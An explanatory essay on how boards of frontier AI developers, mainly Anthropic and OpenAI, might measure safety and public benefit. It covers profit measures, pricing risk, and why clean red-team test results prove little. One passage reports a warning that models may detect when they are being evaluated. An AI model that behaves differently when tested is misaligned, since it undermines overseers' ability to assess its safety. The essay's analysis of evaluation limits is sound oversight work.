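# Measuring AI safety and societal benefit for corporate boards

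## What boards do with measures

Company directors oversee a business largely through numbers that other people prepare. Long-established accounting rules set out how a company calculates its revenue and profit, and an outside auditor checks the result. There are no agreed rules for measuring how safe a company's AI systems are or how much they benefit the public. Yet some frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised to pursue both safety and public benefit, and their boards have to judge whether managers are keeping that promise.

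Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced this difficulty as a listed company since November 19, 2026. It was the first frontier AI developer to list its shares, and the first day's trading valued it at more than $2 trillion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, names it "Anthropic, PBC", short for public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The benefit Anthropic chose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026).

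Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit. It has this leeway because the phrase gives no unit, no date, and no level at which the company would have achieved the benefit.

### What a board decides

A company's board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else, as Anthropic explained in a 2023 description of its own governance. Directors typically approve the budget and strategy, set the chief executive's pay, and decide a few matters too large to delegate. They leave running the company to managers, who are responsible for training the models, running safety tests and responding to customers.

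Directors see very little of a company's work first-hand. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites the filing's headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's board has seven seats. Its directors learn about the staff's work through summaries, mostly from the managers whose performance they have to judge, and a good part of each summary is figures.

The usual rules of company law also give directors a reason to focus on the figures that matter to stockholders. Stockholders elect directors, can remove them and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. According to Anthropic's description, customers and suppliers can bargain over their terms with a company, while the general public has no contract with it and no way to charge it for harm. A director who relies on the accounts alone will therefore see the results of dealings with customers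 and suppliers but miss harm to the public.

### Four uses of a number

Boards use numbers in four ways, and each makes its own demands.

One use of a measure is to set an objective. The board tells managers what to achieve and by when, such as a specific revenue figure for next year or an outside examination of every new model before release. Managers must be able to change the number through their own efforts, and it must still measure the same thing once they start trying to change it.

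Boards also use measures to watch for trouble. These measures can be rough, as long as they change when conditions change, preferably early. A false alarm leads only to a conversation, and nobody needs to agree on the ideal value.

Choosing between options, such as releasing a model now or testing it for another three months, is harder because the board has to compare outcomes that have not happened yet. Such choices can be expensive. Anthropic warned investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To use numbers for such a choice, directors need an estimate of what each option would change and a way to weigh the safety gained against the money lost.

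Finally, boards use measures to reward executives. Anthropic said in 2023 that its governance is meant, for example, to give leaders an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting a first-to-market release above everything else. A measure that decides an executive's bonus should reflect the executive's work rather than luck, and someone with no stake in the bonus should check it.

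A number can be good for one of these uses and bad for another. Suppose that staff at a developer log every time a model does something dangerous in testing, and that the number of entries rises from 40 in one quarter to 65 in the next. This is useful to a board that is watching for trouble. Either the models are behaving worse or the staff are looking harder, and directors will want to know which. But if the chief executive's bonus depends on a shorter log, the easiest way to earn it is to record less, and the board then pays the bonus and loses the warning. The log also can't settle whether to release the next model, because every entry concerns an earlier one.

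### Indicators, targets and thresholds

The length of the log is an indicator, a quantity defined by a stated rule that people take as a sign of something harder to observe. The directors care about how dangerous the models are, but they count log entries because those are easier to observe.

A target is a value of an indicator that the board tells managers to reach. A risk threshold is a level of danger, fixed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. The two are easy to confuse because both can use the same indicator. For example, a board might set a target of fewer than 50 entries a quarter and also rule that at 100 entries all testing stops until an outsider has reviewed it. Managers who miss the target have done less well than the board hoped, but once entries reach the threshold, managers no longer decide whether testing continues, if the board keeps to its rule.

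Staying below a risk threshold may be only a minimum requirement for release. People still have to judge whether the model is safe enough, and they may find it too dangerous for reasons that nobody thought of when writing the threshold. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee that can require more safeguards or halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The commitment appears in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

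### Scales that rank and scales that add

How a board can use a figure also depends on the figure's scale. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished the four standard types of scale, two of which matter most here. An ordinal scale only ranks things. School grades are ordinal, and so are the red, amber and green lights on a management dashboard. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so its values can be added, averaged and divided. Money is measured on a ratio scale, so two losses of $1 million make a loss of $2 million.

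Converting grades to numbers and doing arithmetic on them can produce a ranking that depends on which numbers were chosen. Suppose an assessor grades two developers on security and on model testing. The first gets an A and a D, and the second gets two Bs. Under the common coding, in which A is 4, B is 3, C is 2 and D is 1, the second developer leads by 6 to 5. But the grades fix only the order, so any coding that keeps the order is equally legitimate. If A is worth 10 and the other values stay the same, the first developer leads by 11 to 6. To defend a coding, whoever chose it would have to argue that excellent security is worth that many times as much as good security.

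An incident total can be correct but useless to a director because it doesn't show how severe each incident was. For example, a leaked memo and a model breaking into a hospital's network would count as two incidents.

An ordinal scale is often enough for monitoring, since a rating worse than last quarter's is reason to ask questions. It helps much less when directors must decide whether a reduction in risk is worth its cost. Suppose a three-month delay would cost $2 billion and lower a model's risk from "high" to "moderate". The directors cannot tell how large that reduction is. If they instead had an estimate that the delay would cut the chance of a particular disaster from 2% to 1%, they could compare the cost with the expected loss prevented. For a disaster that would do damage worth *L*, the delay prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × *L*, which exceeds $2 billion whenever *L* is above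 $200 billion. The directors can then debate specific figures, but they can also be badly misled, because the calculation looks just as exact when the 2% is a guess.

### When two figures are comparable

Directors rarely learn much from one figure alone. They want to know whether it is better than last year's or a competitor's. The figures are comparable only if they use the same unit, method and boundary (what is counted and what is left out) and cover periods of the same length.

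Suppose one developer publishes a rate of 2 harmful answers per 1,000 and another publishes a rate of 1 per 1,000. Any one of four differences in measurement could produce the whole gap, even if the second developer's model is no safer. The units may differ, if the first developer counts single answers and the second counts whole conversations. The boundaries may differ, if the first includes business customers who build their own products on its model and the second covers only its own chatbot. The detection methods may differ, if one relies on an automatic filter and the other on human reviewers, who catch different things. The periods may also differ, if one figure covers the month after a launch, when people are trying hardest to make the model misbehave, and the other covers a quiet year.

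The same conditions apply to a single company over time. A developer that installs a better filter in June will probably find more harmful answers in July. Nobody can tell whether the model has got worse until the developer also runs the new filter on May's conversations.

Financial figures need this check too. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round in May 2026 and at more than $2 trillion six months later. Both figures are dollar values for the whole company, but the first came from a price the company agreed with a group of investors and the second from open trading on a stock exchange. Some of the increase may come from this change of method. A reader can find out how each figure was produced and allow for the difference, which is seldom possible with two safety figures from two developers.

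### Who oversees safety at Anthropic

Responsibility at Anthropic lies with the board, which has a safety and risk committee, and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors. The trust holds a special class of shares that have no economic value but let it elect and remove those directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says they also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, particularly on AI's risks and its effects on society.

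The trust has five seats and has had four trustees since October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an executive at Anthropic.

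The trust gained a majority of the board's seven authorised seats in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists five other directors: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; Yasmin Razavi; Reed Hastings; and Chris Liddell. The trust's majority includes a seat it has yet to fill. Its current appointees, Narasimhan, Hastings and Liddell, are half of the six sitting directors.

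The trust's power is indirect. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit notes, and it has no stated power to stop a model's release. If the trustees think the company is taking too much risk, they can offer advice or replace directors. To do this, they need figures that show over months or years whether the board is doing its job. A test result just before a launch would be of little use to them unless the directors were willing to listen.

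Anthropic's founders and other stockholders also limit the trust's power. A single share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's control. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. On thezvi's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust also looks to thezvi more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

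### Who oversees safety at OpenAI

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained that commitment and several others in October 2025 in return for not objecting to the company's new structure.

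The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything more they get on safety and security. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had been one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's first trustees in 2023, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and he too is only an observer on the company's. There is otherwise little separation between the two boards. Jennings required only two foundation directors who do not also serve the company, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

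Because the committee can halt a release, it needs different figures than Anthropic's trustees do. It has to decide about a particular model, often under time pressure, so it needs evidence about that model before the public gets it. Anthropic's directors balance safety against shareholders' returns, among other things. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In principle, they don't have to put a dollar value on safety, but they still have to weigh a model's dangers against the good it might do, since the mission covers both.

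Unlike shareholders and the public, Kolter and Christiano can ask to see OpenAI's internal evidence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

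## Is profit a clear target?

One response to the difficulty of measuring safety is to stop trying. The board sets a financial goal, and the law deals with harm to the public. People who favour this approach often say that profit is a clear target and that the alternatives are not. Their argument has five premises:

1. Shared accounting rules define profit, and auditors check it.
2. Profit puts unlike effects, such as salaries, electricity bills and sales, on one scale.
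3. An outsider can trace a company's profit to that company.
4. More profit is always better than less.
5. Safety and public benefit lack all four of these advantages.

If all five are true, a board should use profit to judge whether managers have done their job. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are a hard test of this argument because some profit figures show a profit and others show a loss for the same months.

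### Several profits from one company

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus for its share sale. Revenue rose from $11,555 million in the second quarter to $16,956 million in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as computing, research and salaries.

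Net profit also accounts for interest, tax, and gains or losses on the company's financing. By this measure, Anthropic lost $66.3 billion in the second quarter and $23.3 billion in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this profit was 19% of revenue in the second quarter and 15% in the third, or roughly $2.2 billion and $2.5 billion. It was $1.6 billion for the first half of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*.

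| Billions of dollars, 2026 | April to June | July to September | January to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Adjusted operating profit | about 2.2 | about 2.5 | about 4.1 |
| Operating profit | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Net profit | −66.3 | −23.3 | −104.0 |

From the second quarter to the third, adjusted profit rose, operating profit became a loss, and the net loss shrank by almost two-thirds. If the board had promised the chief executive a bonus for improving on the previous quarter's result, he would have earned it if the board used adjusted profit or net loss, but not if it used operating profit.

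Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing capacity under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the donation matching. Without the donation charges, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The net loss came from convertible notes, which Anthropic had sold to raise money. These are loans that the company repays in shares instead of cash. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million in return for a promise of shares that are worth $100 million that day. A year later the company's value has tripled, so the promised shares are worth $300 million. The company must now record a debt of $300 million and report the $200 million increase as a loss, although it has paid out no cash.

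Boran, in *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*, attributes $94.3 billion of the nine-month net loss to the charge for notes and similar instruments. The operating loss accounts for another $1.3 billion, and other non-operating items for the remaining $8.5 billion or so. The debt disappears once the notes convert into shares.

Whether the charge is a real expense is debatable, and thezvi says it is in some senses but not in others. In the invented example, the existing shareholders have given up a $300 million stake in the company for $100 million, which is a real cost to them. But the charge isn't a cost of running the business, and it grows as the business does better. A manager told to maximise Anthropic's net profit in 2026 could have raised it by persuading investors that the company was worth less.

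Cash flow, the money coming in minus the money going out, gives yet another result. thezvi reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, when it had an operating loss of $693 million. Part of the difference comes from paying staff in shares, which is an expense but uses no cash. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that interest on the company's savings also brought in more than $1 billion. Customers may also pay before the company delivers the service, which can widen the gap.

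Operating profit shows whether sales covered the cost of running the business, and cash flow shows whether the business has enough cash to keep going. Net profit shows what was left for existing shareholders after every recorded gain and loss. Each has a stated rule, so two accountants with the same records should get close to the same result. But the board still has to choose which kind of profit to use as its target.

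### How much the auditor checks

Auditors examine a company's annual accounts, but the quarterly figures in Anthropic's amended prospectus are unaudited, as Rijo notes. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, doesn't vouch for them either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate.

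Some of the figures depend heavily on judgment. Before November 19, Anthropic's shares had no public market price, so the company had to estimate what the notes were worth. Adjusted profit involves even more judgment because the company decides what to exclude, although US rules require it to show how the adjusted figure differs from the standard one.

Even so, directors get far more help measuring profit than measuring safety. No law requires an independent audit of whether a public benefit corporation is fulfilling its mission, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

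### What the single scale leaves out

Money puts different things on one scale, so a board can subtract salaries and electricity bills from sales. But the scale covers only effects that somebody pays for, so it misses harm to strangers until a court or regulator makes the developer pay.

US accounting rules widen this gap for rare disasters. A company records an uncertain future loss as an expense only when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate its size. A 1 in 250 chance of a catastrophe is far from probable, so it adds nothing to this year's expenses. If the developer spends $2 billion to cut that chance to 1 in 1,000, its reported profit falls by $2 billion, and its accounts record no gain from the lower risk.

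The accounts also miss benefits. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Customers saved what the company lost on usage they would have bought anyway, but a director looking at profit sees only the loss.

### Tracing profit to the company and its managers

Profit is easier to attribute to a company than public benefit is. The law determines which company owns a dollar of revenue, so nobody has to ask whether a competitor would otherwise have earned it. Measuring public benefit does require that kind of comparison. If a developer's model helps a hospital find a treatment, the developer's contribution depends on what the hospital would have done with another company's model.

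The advantage is smaller when the board wants to judge managers, because Anthropic's managers didn't control everything that produced its profit. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September. One customer's change of plan could therefore change the result. The market price of short-term computing affected the operating loss, and investors' enthusiasm drove the net loss. To judge the chief executive's performance, directors have to estimate what a typical chief executive would have achieved in the same market, and the accounts don't include that counterfactual.

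### When more profit is worse

More money is better than less, all else being equal, but raising this quarter's profit often reduces profit in later quarters. Anthropic could have avoided its third-quarter operating loss by renting less short-term computing capacity, but it would then have had less capacity to serve customers during a period of rapid growth.

The 2026 profit figures leave out almost all of the roughly $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The Standard reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts. For example, from 2027 it can leave a computing deal with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. Its $110 billion deal with Amazon, however, runs until 2036.

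*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. At its third-quarter pace, it brings in about $68 billion a year. The commitments may turn out to be the board's best decision or its worst, and directors can't tell which from either the $974 million profit or the $104 billion loss.

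A company's long-term value is today's worth of all the money it will ever pay its investors, adjusted for delay and risk. The usual estimate is the company's market value, which is based on investors' opinions rather than an audit. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. According to The Tech Portal, this valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares already issued, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it had promised but not yet issued. Trading the next day valued it at more than $2 trillion, a rise of at least a third. An analyst at Morningstar thought a fair price was $92, while Melius Research expected $155 within two years. Directors who aim for long-term value therefore have a target that well-informed people estimate very differently.

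### Does safety lack all four advantages?

The last premise is mostly right. No common unit covers both a leaked password and an engineered epidemic, and it is hard to say how much safer one developer's caution makes the world. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic's draft prospectus also warned that models may detect when the company is evaluating them, which limits its ability to assess their safety.

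But safety, like profit, has a clear direction of improvement, even when the amount is unclear. At the same cost, a lower chance of disaster is always better than a higher one. Some quantities related to safety also have ordinary units. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times. This figure measures effort rather than results, and increasing it may be wasteful. Still, a board could define it exactly and ask an outsider to check it.

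The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a board should prefer a precise measure to a rough one. This would be reasonable if both measured the same thing, but a board that cares about disasters learns little from a precise measure of something else.

### Jensen's case for a single objective

The strongest defenders of a financial goal don't rely on the clarity of quarterly profit. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued on moral and political grounds that executives work for the shareholders and should make as much money for them as law and ordinary ethics allow. In his view, an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the tax, without having been elected to do either. Friedman also doubted that executives would know what to do, because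 someone who is good at running a company has no special knowledge of how to fight inflation, for example.

The charge that managers tax people without their consent is weaker against a public benefit corporation. Anthropic warned investors before they bought shares that its board might not settle conflicts in their favour, CNA reports. Friedman also accepted that people could set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its managers would then have a goal other than profit. The doubt about whether managers can know how to serve society remains, and it is a problem of measurement.

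Michael Jensen, a Harvard economist, gave a logical argument for this doubt in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He argued that nobody can maximise two quantities at once unless they always rise and fall together. Suppose a board tells a manager to maximise both profit and market share. Price cuts may raise both for a while, but eventually each further gain in market share reduces profit. The manager can't tell from the instruction whether to keep cutting prices, and can claim to have followed it either way.

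Jensen concluded that a company should judge itself by one score, its long-run market value. He rejected maximising the current year's profit because he thought doing so could destroy value. Anthropic's conflicting 2026 figures therefore don't count against his view. But long-run value lacks much of the clarity that made profit attractive, because nobody audits it.

Jensen's logic is sound, but it shows only that a board needs some rule for trading one aim against another. A board could maximise profit, *p*, alone. It could instead maximise *p* + *w* × *s*, where *s* is safety and *w* is the amount of profit it would give up for one more unit of safety. Both rules give a single score and rank every option, so both satisfy Jensen's logic. A board needs a further reason to prefer maximising profit alone.

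Jensen argued that society gains when companies maximise their value, because a company that sells its products for more than its inputs cost has normally created something worth more than what it used up. He recognised that this fails when a company harms people who have no dealings with it, and said governments should correct such failures. For a frontier AI developer, the case for a purely financial goal therefore depends on how well the law already makes developers pay for the dangers they create.

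### The price of a delay

An invented example shows what choosing *w* involves. A frontier AI developer has finished a model, and its staff estimate a 0.4% chance that releasing it now would lead to a particular disaster. Another three months of testing would cut the chance to 0.1% and cost the company $2 billion. If the disaster would do damage worth *D*, the delay prevents an expected loss of

(0.004 − 0.001) × *D* = 0.003 × *D*

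This exceeds $2 billion when *D* is more than about $667 billion. If all the damage were deaths, and the board valued each life at $13 million, close to the figures US regulators use, the break-even point would be about 51,000 deaths.

Many directors would dislike making this calculation, but their decision puts an implicit price on preventing the disaster even if they decide by instinct or after a long discussion of values. If they accept the estimates and delay the model, they act as if prevention were worth at least $667 billion, and if they release it, they act as if prevention were worth less.

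A board can more easily be inconsistent if it doesn't state the price it puts on the disaster. Suppose that in March the directors spend $600 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and in June they reject a $600 million safeguard that would cut it by 0.3 points. The March decision makes sense only if the damage would be at least $600 billion, and the June decision only if it would be less than $200 billion. Reversing the two decisions would have reduced the risk three times as much for the same money.

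If the three months of testing lower the chance of a disaster by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.3, the break-even damage rises to about $6.7 trillion. No developer has seen enough disasters to determine which estimate is right by counting them. Directors can still use the calculation to find out what they disagree about. If one director thinks the damage would be $5 trillion and another doubts that testing lowers the chance by 0.3 points, they need different evidence to change their minds.

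A board concerned only with long-run value would sometimes pay for the delay, because a disaster could ruin the company. If the disaster would wipe out a company worth $2 trillion, the delay saves its shareholders an expected $6 billion at a cost of $2 billion. For a company worth $100 billion, the same delay saves shareholders an expected $300 million, so the board would release the model without delaying. The public faces the same danger in both cases. Share value is a poor guide to disasters larger than the company, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

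### Profit with a safety floor

A board can also keep profit as the single objective and set a fixed limit on the chance of disaster. Managers then maximise profit only among options that stay below that limit. This meets Jensen's requirement that managers have one thing to maximise. Boards already treat the law similarly, since managers may not break it even when doing so would increase profit.

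Setting a floor also puts a price on risk. In the example, a risk limit of 0.4% lets the developer release the model at once, while a limit of 0.1% forces the delay and costs $2 billion. A board that knowingly accepts that cost pays the same price per unit of risk as one that did the calculation. Economists call this a shadow price, meaning the profit a company gives up when a limit becomes slightly stricter.

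A fixed limit also produces odd results for risks close to it. With a limit of 0.1%, managers must pay any amount to bring a risk of 0.11% down to the limit, but have no reason to spend a dollar on reducing a risk of 0.09%. Setting a price on risk avoids this jump. However, managers who want to release a model can argue about the price each time, whereas a limit fixed in advance leaves them less to argue about. Both methods require someone to estimate the risk, and managers have a reason to hope for a low estimate.

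### Shareholders who want more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that serving shareholders does not always mean making them richer. They pointed out that shareholders have ethical concerns and often accept lower returns or higher prices for the sake of others.

Friedman would answer that the company should earn the money and let shareholders give it away as they choose. This works when making money and doing good are separate activities. Shareholders can donate to a charity about as well as a company can, so Friedman could fairly object to Anthropic's $2.0 billion of donation charges. His argument fails when the company can prevent a harm much more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. Hart and Zingales gave the example of a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder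 who worries about mass shootings may achieve less by spending the extra dividend on gun control than the shop would by not selling the magazines. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a large AI disaster, because shareholders couldn't use their dividends to undo it.

Hart and Zingales proposed that companies find out what shareholders want by letting them vote on such policies. At Anthropic, such a vote would reveal little about what the public shareholders want, because the founders can outvote them. People who own no shares would have no say, though they might bear most of the harm. Voters would also need to know roughly what they are choosing between. A shareholder asked to give up $2 billion of sales for more safety needs the same estimate of risk as the directors do.

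### Directors who answer to many interests

Jensen also thought that managers with several aims become unaccountable, because they can always defend a failure on one by pointing to another. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, legal scholars, developed this objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that directors who may weigh the interests of employees, customers and the public will mostly keep serving shareholders and themselves, because shareholders elect directors and companies pay them in shares. The wider discretion then protects poor managers from shareholders without doing much for anyone else. It may also weaken the pressure for regulation that would protect the public.

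Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence included a 2019 statement in which 181 chief executives of large US companies committed to serving all stakeholders. They asked the companies which person or body had approved signing it. Only one of the 48 that replied said its board had approved it, which suggests that the others didn't expect the statement to change much.

Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita found stronger evidence in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021). They studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in US states whose laws let directors consider the interests of groups other than shareholders. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little protection for employees or anyone else.

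The best reply is that these directors mostly owed their seats to shareholders. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose most of its board, so its directors have less reason to put investors first. This answers the worry about incentives better than the worry about accountability. CNA reports that Anthropic told investors its directors are protected from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests they must balance. Delaware's courts have so far decided few cases about such boards. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide freedom, since they can defend almost any decision as good for long-term value, but their shareholders can at least judge them by the share price. The trustees need a comparable measure for safety to tell whether a board is careful or only sounds careful.

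In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Tallarita doubted that board independence would be enough. The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and taken him back within days. The board had complete formal control and no duty to maximise profit, but it needed investors' money and the staff's skills to run the company, and both groups wanted Altman back. Tallarita concluded that even an inventive structure struggles to restrain the profit motive, and that independent directors with a social mission may still not know how to keep AI safe.

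One reply is that OpenAI's directors gave the staff little reason to support them. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them but published no evidence. If he had broken a limit on risk that the company had agreed in advance, they could have pointed to it. This might not have changed the outcome, because many employees also had valuable shares at stake, but others could have checked the directors' claim.

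### Guardians who sacrifice too little or too much

Most critics fear that people appointed to protect a company's mission will give in to pressure for profit. Fried and Reiter, who call these people "mission guardians", argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that guardians who don't answer to investors may instead sacrifice too much profit, and may even damage the mission itself.

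Their first case is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it gave a group of independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their investments in Unilever, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently.

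Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. A threat by about 700 of its 770 employees to leave for Microsoft nearly wiped out the investors, and several of the people reportedly most concerned about safety later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic runs less risk of such a crisis because a supermajority of its stockholders can override the trust. They call this failsafe a "kill switch" and expect it to discourage the trustees from going too far.

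This protection only restrains trustees who would sacrifice too much profit, and it may make the others more timid. Fried and Reiter described investors removing the guardians, but if thezvi reads the filing correctly, the share sale has given that power to the founders and employees.

Two cases are also a small sample, and only one of the failures is easy to verify. Ben & Jerry's is still on sale in Israel, which anyone can check, but nobody has measured whether OpenAI became less safe after 2023. Fried and Reiter say only that it may have.

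Their distinction between too little and too much also requires some idea of the right amount. In the delay example, guardians sacrifice too much if they spend $2 billion to avert a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, but too little if they refuse to spend it when the damage would be $5 trillion. If guardians state in advance roughly what price they put on risk, investors and safety advocates can both hold them to it. Otherwise, an investor can call a three-month delay reckless with shareholders' money while a safety researcher calls it far too short, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

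## Why a record without disasters proves little

A board that has put a price on risk still needs to estimate the risk, and the easiest place to look is the company's own history. Suppose a developer has released ten models and none has led to a disaster. If each release carried a 0.4% chance of disaster, as in the delay example, the chance of no disasters across all ten would be 96%. If longer testing had cut the risk per release to 0.1%, that chance would be 99%. The developer would almost certainly have a clean record either way, so the record doesn't help directors decide whether the extra testing is worth $2 billion.

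Safety here means a low chance of serious harm. Nobody can observe that chance directly, but a simple statistical calculation gives the highest value reasonably compatible with a record without serious harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone tests it, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. A single test goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

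(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the *n* tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a high rate seemed before the tests.

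A thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, that could mean 3,000 failures daily, though the true number may be zero.

The rule requires a great deal of evidence when the acceptable rate is low. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a company would have to drive self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

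Tests of AI models are usually small, so a clean result doesn't rule out rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model that handles all 520 safely could still fail on one such request in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get a clean result 59% of the time.

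Kaur thinks such tests are useful for detecting common failures. Suppose directors think it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1% or to 0.5% of such requests. After 520 harmless answers, the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the 0.1% rate only to about 44%.

### Why the rule flatters AI tests

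The calculation assumes that every test is independent. But test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts therefore provide about as much evidence as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation, but any such clustering weakens the evidence from a test with no failures.

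Failures in real use also come in clusters. Someone who finds a wording that gets past a model's safeguards can post it online, and thousands of people can copy it. An average of 3,000 failures a day might then mean almost none for a month and 90,000 on a single day.

The rule also assumes that the model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) explains that even in ordinary software, fixing one fault can introduce another, and the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Their data also show that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold, because engineers found and fixed the most frequent faults first.

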